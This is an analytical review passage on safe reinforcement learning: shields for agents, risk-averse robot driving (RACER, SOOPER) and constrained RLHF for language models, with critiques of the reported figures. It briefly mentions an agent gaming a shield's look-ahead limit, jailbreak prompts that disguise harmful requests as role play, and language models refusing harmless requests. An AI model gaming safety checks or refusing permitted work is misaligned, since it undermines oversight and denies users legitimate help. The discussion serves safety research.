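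Jansen and colleagues loosen the shield when the agent stops making progress and tighten it again once the agent moves on. This could free an idle robot, but it also reduces protection where every way forward is risky.

### Training with a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in two grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. The shielded agents kept to their rules, performed at least as well as the unshielded agents and in most cases learned faster. The unshielded car agent was still crashing at the end of training. The models of both grid worlds were exact, so the grid-world results don't show how well a shield works when its model is wrong.

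Jansen and colleagues trained agents to play Pac-Man with a shield that looked ten steps ahead. Its model of the ghosts came from observing them in smaller mazes. The table gives averages over 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score, no shield | Score, shield | Wins, no shield | Wins, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
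| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

Three or four ghosts can surround the player, and a ten-step look-ahead can't prevent this for long. The shield still raised the score in the largest maze, because the player survived longer and collected more dots.

In a second task, a forklift delivered packages in a warehouse shared with other forklifts. Shielding only the eight crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest, raised the share of successful episodes from 16% to 71%. Shielding more crossings had very little additional effect. A shield may therefore need to restrict only a few dangerous decisions.

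The shield for the largest Pac-Man maze took about five and a half hours to compute. Könighofer and colleagues avoided this delay by computing the shield during play. They used a two-player version of the game Snake in which a snake can choose its direction only at crossings. While the snake moves along a corridor, the program computes the risks of its options at the next crossing. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the slowest case, and the experiments used a look-ahead of 15 steps. The computing time grows exponentially with the look-ahead and has no guaranteed maximum, so the method suits tasks in which the agent can wait for an answer.

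A simple learning agent that trained and played with the shield won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for an agent trained without one. Könighofer and colleagues then trained deep Q-learning agents, which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action, in four ways:

- without a shield;
- with a strict shield, δ = 0.01;
- with the same strict shield and a penalty of 100 for every action it blocked;
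- with a permissive shield, δ = 0.5, and the same penalty.

All the shielded agents earned more during training than the unshielded one. When the rewards favoured eating apples, the strict shields did slightly worse than the permissive one because they made the snake too timid. They kept it away from apples whenever there was a small risk of a collision, which gave the opponent time to finish its own apples first.

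### When the agent can't see everything

A robot with a short range of vision may not know which state it is in. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tracks the set of states that fit what the agent has seen and done so far. It allows an action only if the agent could still keep the safety rule from every set of states that might result.

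The rule is that the agent must never enter a bad state and must always be able to reach its goal with probability one. The shield therefore also blocks dead ends, where the agent would be safe but unable to reach its goal. However, it can't make the agent move towards the goal. The proof that the agent eventually gets there assumes that the agent keeps trying every allowed action, and doesn't limit how long this takes. In a task where the agent had to escape from a faster robot, an agent that chose actions at random reached the exit in about 8% of episodes with the shield and about 1% without it.

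The guarantee depends only on which transitions are possible, so the model doesn't need correct probabilities. For the full rule, the model must contain exactly the transitions that can happen. If the agent only has to avoid bad states, the model may include transitions that never happen, but it can't omit any real one. Because the shield ignores probabilities, it is immune to the kind of error that turned careful's 1% into 1.2%, but it also treats every possible accident as forbidden, however unlikely.

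Training without a shield can also produce a timid agent. In a task with patrolling robots, the reward was 1,000 for reaching the goal, −1,000 for being caught and −1 for every step. The unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner that the robots couldn't reach. Its average return was −100, compared with 991 for the best policy. A shield can help by letting the agent survive long enough to find rewards. In a maze with hidden traps, a random agent crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded random agent reached the exit after about 47.

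### Taking the shield away

Könighofer and colleagues also tested their Snake agents without the shield. The table shows how many of 1,000 games each agent won when its rewards encouraged it to cut off the other snake.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with the strict shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
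| Permissive shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

Every agent that had trained with a shield did worse without it than the agent that had never had one. In tests at intervals during training, the shielded agents also collided more often once the shield was off. The best of the three shielded agents had trained with the strict shield and penalties, so strictness alone doesn't explain this. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the agents learned less from penalties than they would have from real collisions, because they were penalised for actions that might lead to a collision several steps later.

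With the strict shield on, all four agents won between 906 and 925 games, a range small enough to be due to chance. Training with the shield therefore made little difference to how often an agent won if it kept the shield after training, but it did reduce crashes during learning.

Carr and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that agents trained with a shield can stay safe after it is switched off. The table shows the number of episodes with a safety violation, averaged over six tasks. Training lasted 5,000 episodes and used REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method.

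| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Carr and colleagues' shield prevented every violation until they switched it off after 1,000 episodes. The 1,867 violations after a sudden switch-off therefore occurred in 47% of the remaining 4,000 episodes. Abrupt removal was dangerous in both studies, and only the agents whose shield faded out stayed almost completely safe.

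The main difference between the set-ups is that, after the shield was removed, the Snake agents played their test games without learning from them, while Carr and colleagues' agents kept training. Further training isn't enough by itself, because the agents that lost their shield suddenly also trained for 4,000 more episodes and still ended with 502 violations. Fading the shield gradually probably worked better because the agent met a few dangers at a time while most of its episodes still succeeded.

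Some other differences may have contributed:

- In Snake, cutting off the opponent is both profitable and dangerous. In the tasks of Carr and colleagues, entering a hazard earns nothing, so a good route learned with the shield is still good without it.
- The unshielded Snake agent was already a strong player. The unshielded agents of Carr and colleagues often failed, so the agents trained with a shield had a much weaker rival.
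- Deep Q-learning estimates a value even for actions that the shield has always blocked, and without penalties nothing corrects those estimates. REINFORCE makes successful actions more likely, which leaves the blocked ones comparatively unlikely.

Fading out the shield in Snake would test the main explanation directly, as would testing the agents of Carr and colleagues right after the switch-off, before any further learning. Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to assume that an agent trained with a shield still needs it. Fading also led to an average of 27 violations in these tasks. Carr and colleagues recommend it for shields that are too conservative, for example when entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical.

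### Shields that learn their model

Designers often know what can happen in a task but not how likely it is. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) start with the possible transitions and estimate their probabilities while the agent trains. Each estimate is an interval that narrows as data come in. Their standard shield assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals, looks 100 steps ahead and uses δ = 5%. If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows actions within one percentage point of the safest one. They recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes.

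The shield should become less cautious as it learns, but the agent can only collect data about an action by taking it. Suppose that in the three-policy example δ is 1.5% and the current estimate of the careful policy's accident risk is 1%. By Hoeffding's inequality, it takes about 60,000 attempts to be 90% confident that the estimate is within half a percentage point of the truth, and about 600 of those would end in accidents. Until then, a pessimistic shield would allow only the idle policy, which needs no data because it cannot cause an accident. Tighter bounds for rare events would reduce the number of attempts needed, but the agent still couldn't gather data on the careful policy while the shield blocked it.

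Brorholt and colleagues handle this problem with their standard method, which narrows the intervals faster but without a statistical guarantee. They also let the agent ignore the shield and take a random action on 5% of steps. The shield therefore doesn't fully protect the agent during training.

The experiments tested the method in five simulated tasks. In one, called gravity, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it.

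| Shield in the gravity task | Average return | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Learned probabilities | 8.27 | about 4% |
| True probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

The agent with the learned shield earned 58% less than the one whose shield used the true probabilities, although both were about equally safe. This gap is one of the few direct measurements of timidity in a shielded agent, because the second agent's earnings show what a better-informed shield would have allowed.

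Updating the shield more often made the agent more timid. In the gravity task, updating every 250 episodes gave a return of −2.32, with no unsafe episodes. Updating every 1,500 episodes gave a return of 11.02, with 3.5% of episodes unsafe, and updating every 2,000 gave 12.92, with 8.2% unsafe. Before the first update, nearly every action looks unsafe, so the shield relies on its fallback, which probably lets the agent explore more widely. An early update is based on less data and can confine the agent to the few routes it has already explored.

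In a task where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, 8.3% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, above the 5% threshold. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent had explored one imperfect route more than the others, so that route's intervals were narrower and it looked safer. The shield then kept the agent on it, even though a safer route might have existed.

The look-ahead matters as much as the threshold. In a task called crossroads, the agent chooses between two 100-step roads. One road is safe, and on the other the agent earns more but may slip into an unsafe state. The table shows both tasks with δ still at 5%.

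| Steps ahead | Gravity return | Gravity, unsafe episodes | Crossroads return | Crossroads, unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 75 | 13.55 | 6.9% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% | 5.12 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% | 5.12 | 0% |

In the crossroads task, a shield that looked up to 75 steps ahead let the agent take the dangerous road. With or without this shield, 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. The agent satisfied the shield's limit at the junction without avoiding the danger, so this is a case of gaming, though the agent only had to follow its rewards. In the gravity task, a longer look-ahead made the agent steadily safer and more timid. Looking 200 steps ahead instead of 100 reduced unsafe episodes by 2.5 percentage points and the remaining return by 85%.

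### From a remaining budget to a limit at each step

A fixed threshold takes no account of how much risk the agent has already taken. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, derives the limit from a cost budget for the whole episode. At each step, the most that an action may cost is

(budget left) / (steps left),

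multiplied by a factor of at most 1 that tightens the limit in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If the chosen action costs more than this, the shield replaces it with a safer one. The total cost then stays within the budget, provided that the shield knows each action's cost in advance and always has a cheap enough replacement. Neither condition is certain on a real road, where the same manoeuvre can end well or badly.

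Tomashevskiy argues that the shield becomes stricter as the agent uses up its budget, but apart from the traffic factor, the formula implies otherwise. An action that passes the test costs no more than an equal share of the remaining budget, so the share for each later step stays the same or grows. The limit can tighten only if an action turns out to cost more than the shield allowed.

The rule works badly when costs are all or nothing. Safety Gym, for example, sets a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps and gives each unsafe step a cost of 1. The limit starts at 0.025, so the shield at first blocks every unsafe step. If the agent incurs no cost, the limit reaches 1 when 25 steps are left, and the agent may then act unsafely at every remaining step. It would keep exactly to its budget, but only by being reckless for 25 steps after being needlessly timid for 975. Tomashevskiy's driving tasks use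 costs that rise gradually as the car gets closer to other vehicles or the edge of the road, which should make this problem milder.

In four simulated driving tasks, adding the shield to an already trained agent reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The reductions in individual tasks ranged from 84% to 96%. Tomashevskiy also reports that shielded cars often drove closer to other vehicles than unshielded ones, and takes this as a sign that the shield isn't too cautious.

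The evidence for that second claim is weak. The paper reports no task returns, such as how quickly the cars made progress, and doesn't compare the shield with one that has a fixed threshold. A car that kept braking in dense traffic could also have few collisions and small gaps. The distance figures are also unreliable. Some appear under average changes in traffic in the main text but under high changes in the appendix. Many of the standard deviations are identical for collision rates, proximity risk and distances, although these are different quantities. A theorem in the paper limits how much the shield can reduce return, but its proof adds up the reward lost at each replaced action as if the car then continued from the same position. The proof therefore omits later losses, such as those of a car that may miss its exit because the shield keeps it from changing lanes.

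## Trials on physical robots, in working systems and in language models

A simulated car can crash thousands of times without damage, but a real one may break, and someone has to set it upright again. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) used a CVaR objective to reduce crashes while a one-tenth-scale car learned to drive fast over uneven ground outdoors. The car earned rewards for its speed towards the next checkpoint.

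### Ignorance and chance

A driver may be unsure whether a bump will overturn the car, either because bumps are unpredictable or because they have never taken one at that speed. More experience removes the second kind of uncertainty (ignorance) but not the first (chance). RACER represents both with an ensemble of neural networks trained separately on the same driving data. Each network predicts a distribution of returns, which represents chance. The networks' predictions tend to differ more in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones, so the differences between them represent ignorance.

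The program pools these predictions into one distribution and favours actions with a high CVaR. Suppose a safe run returns 10 and a rollover returns 0. Four of five networks predict no risk of a rollover, and the fifth predicts a 50% chance. The pooled chance is 10%, so the average return is 9. The CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes is 0, because all of them are rollovers. Averaging the five networks' separate CVaRs would give 8. Stachowicz and Levine prove that the pooled CVaR is never higher than this average, so disagreement between the networks can lower an action's score but can't raise it.

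The score would also be 0 if all five networks predicted a 10% chance of a rollover, so at any one moment the objective scores ignorance and chance the same way. If the fifth network is wrong, though, more data should correct it and the agent will stop avoiding the action, whereas a real 10% risk will remain in every network's predictions.

The car can get that data only by driving close to the speeds it is avoiding. RACER starts with a low speed limit and raises it only while going faster improves the predicted CVaR. It also trains the networks to predict high uncertainty for actions beyond the limit, which discourages sudden jumps to untried speeds.

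### Crashes and speed

Stachowicz and Levine compared RACER on the real car with FastRLAP, an earlier system that learns to maximize average return. Training took about 20 minutes.

| Real car | Crashes in training | Crashes above 2 m/s | Final speed | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastRLAP | 4 | 2 | 2.92 m/s | 5.9 s |
| RACER | 2 | 0 | 3.32 m/s | 5.2 s |

RACER's car was 14% faster and crashed half as often. The paper's introduction puts the crash reduction at more than half, which doesn't match these figures. But the two systems had only six crashes between them, too few to establish a difference in safety. If each crash had been equally likely to happen to either system, RACER would have had two or fewer of the six about a third of the time. The paper doesn't report how much the results varied across repeated runs on the real car.

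The simulated results are more reliable because they average five runs of 250,000 steps. One task was driving on flat ground. In the other, a robot called Cheetah had to run, and it failed if it didn't stay upright.

| Method | Car rollovers | Car speed (m/s) | Cheetah falls | Cheetah speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return only | 287 | 5.87 | 152 | 7.67 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 273 | 5.93 | 80 | 7.45 |
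| Learned shield | 245 | 5.91 | 63 | 5.12 |
| CVaR, assuming normally distributed returns | 253 | 2.33 | 14 | 0.03 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 11 | 9.61 |
| RACER without its measure of ignorance | 122 | 6.10 | 23 | 9.49 |

The fourth method's Cheetah rarely fell but hardly moved. This caution was unnecessary, since RACER's Cheetah ran at 9.61 m/s and fell no more often. Removing RACER's measure of ignorance raised the number of car rollovers by 77%.

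Surprisingly, the cautious agent was also the fastest. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that a network which sees fewer crashes can estimate ordinary returns better. This benefit had a limit. An agent that maximized the average of its worst 10% of outcomes drove faster and failed less often than one that maximized the overall average, but speed fell sharply when the agent considered only the worst 5% or less. (The paper's own α runs the other way, so that a higher value means more caution.)

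RACER recalculates CVaR in every state, a shortcut that Lim and Malik proved unreliable, so its good combination of speed and safety doesn't show that the agent found the best CVaR policy. The method also needs some actions that the designer knows are fairly safe, such as driving slowly. Stachowicz and Levine say a full-scale autonomous car would need a true safety constraint, and they don't present RACER as one.

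### A conservative policy to fall back on

The method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, called SOOPER, does have a cost budget. It starts with a prior policy, which a designer has trained to act conservatively in a simulator or on recorded data. Before each action, the program adds up three amounts:

- the cost so far in the episode;
- the predicted cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy;
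- a surcharge for uncertainty, which grows with the disagreement among several learned models of the car.

If the total is below the budget, the agent takes its action. Otherwise, the prior policy acts. For example, suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4 and the predicted further cost is 3. With a surcharge of 2, the total is 9 and the agent acts. With a surcharge of 4, the total is 11 and the prior policy acts.

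An agent under this rule could get stuck with the prior policy's timid behaviour. SOOPER counters this by training the agent inside its learned model, where each episode ends as soon as the prior policy would take over. The agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would have gone on to collect, which gives it an incentive to avoid the handover when it can collect more by itself. It also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. The resulting data reduce the surcharge and make more actions available.

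The paper proves that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. It also bounds the regret, the sum over all episodes of the gap J*(d) − J(π), which measures timidity. Regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average gap shrinks towards zero. Both proofs assume that the prior policy is safe and that the model's estimates of its own errors are correct.

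### The race car trial

The hardware trial used a small remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Commands and position measurements arrived with delays, which made the car harder to control. The cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, so doubling the speed quadrupled the cost. Unlike a count of accidents, this cost reflects their severity. Leaving the arena also had a cost.

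The prior policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER ended with about twice the prior policy's reward and kept the measured cost within the budget throughout training. In a second experiment, the prior policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and SOOPER again improved on it while staying within the budget.

These results are good evidence that an agent can start out timid and become less so without exceeding an average limit. But the hardware trial compares SOOPER only with its own prior policy, so it doesn't show how much more reward another method could have obtained. A doubling is also easier to achieve when the starting policy is deliberately conservative.

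The paper varied the degree of pessimism only in simulation, in a task where the agent swings up a pole on a moving cart. A larger penalty for uncertainty kept the cost within the budget more consistently but reduced returns modestly. In a Safety Gym task, three prior policies with different levels of caution all led to near-optimal returns within the budget. This suggests that the starting policy's level of caution matters less than whether the agent can learn to act less cautiously.

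In another Safety Gym task, the fallback was to brake. The agent stayed within the budget but learned more slowly than one whose prior policy could already reach a larger goal. A robot that stops in every uncertain situation is safe but probably collects little useful data.

### Systems in daily use

Both cars were research vehicles in short trials. A cooling plant, a video encoder or a trading program can run under a constraint for months, which would reveal failures too rare to show up in a short trial.

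Outsiders could not judge the risk from only the figure that matters most to an operator, such as energy saved. Suppose a server room must stay below 27°C. A controller could save energy by cutting waste or by keeping the room at 26.9°C instead of 24°C, and the second option uses up the safety margin. If the limit applied to average temperature, the controller could even let the room reach 30°C for an hour, as long as other hours were cool enough. Outsiders would also need to know the size of every breach, how often a fallback took over, and how much energy the old controller would have used with the same margin. If all of those records come from the operator, outsiders would need a way to check them.

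### Safe RLHF

A chatbot is reckless if it helps with dangerous requests and timid if it refuses harmless ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model is the policy, the user's prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher rewards.

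A single reward mixes up helpfulness and harm. Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues proposed in 2023, separates them. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, describe the method as follows:

1. People compare responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness.
2. A reward model learns from the first set of comparisons and a cost model from the second. Extra training terms push the cost of harmful responses up and the cost of harmless ones down, so that zero separates the two.
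3. The language model learns to maximize average reward while keeping average cost at or below zero. A Lagrange multiplier sets the price of harm, and another limit keeps the model close to its starting point.

Chittepu and colleagues applied Safe RLHF to a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters. They used GPT-4, a larger language model, to compare the fine-tuned model's answers with those of the starting model on 100 test prompts. GPT-4 rated the fine-tuned model's answers as more helpful on 76 prompts and less helpful on 16, and as less harmful on 77 and more harmful on 6.

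The method therefore improved both qualities, at least in GPT-4's evaluations. But the starting model had been trained only to imitate example answers. Ordinary RLHF might have made it just as helpful, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint.

### How very harmless answers pay for harmful ones

In Safety Gym, a step without an accident has a cost of zero, but in Safe RLHF a harmless answer can have a negative cost, which can offset the cost of a harmful one when the costs are averaged. Suppose that 90% of a model's answers are harmless, with a cost of −2 each, and 10% are seriously harmful, with a cost of 15 each. The average cost is −0.3, so the model stays within the budget of zero.

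Negative costs can also make a model timid. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested LARA, which uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, without retraining the language model. The program samples several answers and picks the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. It chooses λ beforehand on a small set of prompts, by searching for the value at which the average cost just meets the budget.

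For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this value was 0.6. The team also tried λ = 0 and λ = 2. The rewards and costs in the following example are invented, but the multipliers are the ones from the experiment:

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1.4 | −7 |
| Careful answer | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
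| Refusal | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1.8 | 6 |

The three answers correspond to the bold, careful and idle policies. The refusal wins at λ = 2 only because it gets credit for being more harmless than the careful answer. If the program counted every negative cost as zero, the careful answer would win at any λ above one third. The same change would raise the average cost in the earlier example from −0.3 to 1.5, which is over the budget.

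In the experiment, the chosen answers were highly harmful at λ = 0. Raising λ from 0.6 to 2 made them less helpful and only marginally less harmful, so the extra caution was mostly wasted. However, average helpfulness scores don't show how many harmless requests the model refused.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, counted refusals using XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts, which often contain alarming words, and 200 harmful ones. The table shows human verdicts on a model trained with Safe RLHF and one trained with CS-RLHF, the paper's own method.

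| Method | Harmless prompts answered (of 250) | Harmful prompts refused (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 221 | 179 |
| CS-RLHF | 225 | 191 |

Safe RLHF failed to answer about 12% of the harmless prompts and CS-RLHF 10%. The difference is four prompts, so it could easily be due to chance. Both models were somewhat timid, but the comparison has no model trained without a constraint, so it can't show whether constrained training raised or lowered the refusal rate.

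Pandit and colleagues found a much larger problem in Safe RLHF's cost model. When it classified Safe RLHF's answers to the same 450 prompts, it correctly identified only 18 correct answers to harmless prompts and 14 correct refusals of harmful ones. It seemed to react to words instead of meaning. For example, it rated a refusal to help someone obtain government data as unsafe because the refusal called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

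A cost model that penalizes harmless answers should push a language model towards refusing. This cost model also penalized refusals, which may be why Safe RLHF still answered 221 harmless prompts. The size of the problem is uncertain. In a separate test, the cost model rated only 94 of 1,000 Safe RLHF answers as safe, which is surprising for a policy trained to keep such costs low. The way Pandit and colleagues converted its scores into safe or unsafe ratings may partly explain this result.

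They trace the fault to learning from comparisons. Even when two answers are both harmless, people have to say which is worse, and training raises the cost assigned to that one. The comparisons can also outweigh the labels that mark each answer as harmful or harmless, because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of answers. Five answers have five labels but ten possible pairs.

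CS-RLHF trains its cost model on 2,500 prompt-and-response pairs that people labelled as safe or unsafe. The cost lies between 0 and 1, so even an exceptionally harmless answer can't receive a negative cost. But the budget still limits only the average cost across answers.

The labelling rule treats any information that could be used maliciously as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response says to call a locksmith or wait. CS-RLHF's cost model correctly scores this response as safe, but the response doesn't help the novelist. A policy can therefore be timid even when its cost model is accurate, and XSTest may not detect this if it counts an unhelpful reply as an answer.

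CS-RLHF also replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty on any average cost above the budget. Pandit and colleagues state that a penalty of at least R/ε keeps the excess below ε, where R is the largest absolute reward. If rewards can be negative, their argument requires twice that penalty, because two policies' average rewards can differ by 2R. In practice they choose a moderate penalty by experiment, so the evidence that the trained model is safe comes more from tests than from the theorem.

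### High-confidence constraints

Chittepu and colleagues' 2025 paper addresses a different weakness. An average measured on a limited number of prompts may look safe by luck. Their method, HC-RLHF, adds a safety margin during training and a final test:

1. During training, the average cost plus K times its standard deviation must stay within the budget. K is larger when the program has fewer samples.
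2. The trained model answers a separate set of prompts. The program uses a t-test to calculate an upper limit that the true average cost should exceed with a probability of at most δ.
3. If that upper limit is within the budget, the program returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the developer can go back to an earlier model.

The final test still checks the average cost. In the example where one answer in ten has a cost of 15, the standard deviation is 5.1. With δ = 10% and 100 test prompts, the upper limit on the average is typically about 0.4, so the model would probably fail. With 4,000 prompts, the limit is about −0.2 and the model would almost certainly pass. Using more prompts gives a more precise estimate of the average, but one answer in ten is still harmful.

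The training margin gives some protection against such answers, because rare high costs increase the standard deviation. With the paper's settings and a batch of 64 answers, K would be about 0.7, and the example model would need an average cost of about −3.5 instead of zero. But an exceptionally harmless answer also increases the standard deviation, so the margin isn't specific to harm.

HC-RLHF's budget of zero also has no fixed meaning in terms of harm, so a guarantee of meeting it doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm. The model that HC-RLHF uses to learn from comparisons depends only on differences between costs. Adding 5 to every cost leaves its predictions unchanged but raises an average cost of −3 to 2, which is over budget. Safe RLHF uses extra training terms to tie zero to the labels for harm, but Chittepu and colleagues left those terms out.

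In 30 trials with δ = 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the budget. If its true failure rate were 10%, a run of 30 trials without a failure would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But every model passed the final test, so the trials include no case of the test rejecting an unsafe one.

The researchers also tried stricter budgets, with one training run for each. Safe RLHF met budgets of 0, −4 and −7 but failed at −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. The comparison records only whether each model met its budget, not how helpful the models remained at −12, where timidity seems most likely.

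The guarantee also requires that users' prompts resemble those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that it can weaken when people rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

A 2026 successor, which the LARA paper describes briefly, constrains the whole distribution of costs using stochastic dominance, a way of comparing distributions at every level. In the simplest version, costs at or above any given level may not be more frequent for the trained model than in a reference distribution. If 5% of the reference distribution has costs of 15 or more, a model with 10% would fail. This prevents harmless answers from offsetting harmful ones, as they can under a limit on average cost, but only as far as the cost model recognizes harm and the reference distribution is itself acceptable.

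### Who graded the answers

Many of the reported gains were measured by the same learned models that guided training. The table compares these measurements with the judgments of other graders. The HC-RLHF results are for the Llama model.

| Comparison with Safe RLHF | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HC-RLHF, helpfulness when both answers counted as safe | Its training reward model | Won 70% |
| HC-RLHF, helpfulness | GPT-4 | Won 55%, tied 15%, lost 30% |
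| HC-RLHF, harmlessness | GPT-4 | Won 46%, tied 25%, lost 29% |
| CS-RLHF, safe answers to 120 jailbreak prompts | Its training cost model | 106, against 22 for Safe RLHF |
| CS-RLHF, helpfulness | People | Won 51%, tied 6%, lost 43% |
| CS-RLHF, harmlessness | People | Won 58%, tied 3%, lost 39% |

The two graders roughly agree on HC-RLHF's helpfulness, since it won 65% of GPT-4's comparisons, excluding ties. Its advantage in harmlessness is less certain, because two equally harmless models compared on 100 prompts would show a gap as large as 46 to 29 about 6% of the time.

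The contrast is greater for CS-RLHF. On jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, for instance as role play, it gave almost five times as many safe answers as Safe RLHF, according to its own cost model. People preferred CS-RLHF by a much smaller margin. They judged answers to a broader set of 1,172 prompts, so the results aren't directly comparable, but their judgments are better evidence because training didn't optimize for them.

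In the LARA experiments, GPT-4o-mini graded answers for helpfulness and harmlessness separately, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Its two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for a separate pair of reward and cost models. GPT-4o-mini's ratings also differed little between answers chosen at different values of λ. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that it tends to merge the two qualities, and they recommend the reward and cost models for judging the trade-off.

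That recommendation is only partly convincing. A low correlation shows that the two scores differ, but a grader that assigned scores at random would also produce one. The reward and cost models also come from the group that published Safe RLHF's code, and Safe RLHF got the best overall results in that comparison. It also did best with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, so its lead is less likely to come only from being scored by its own group's models.
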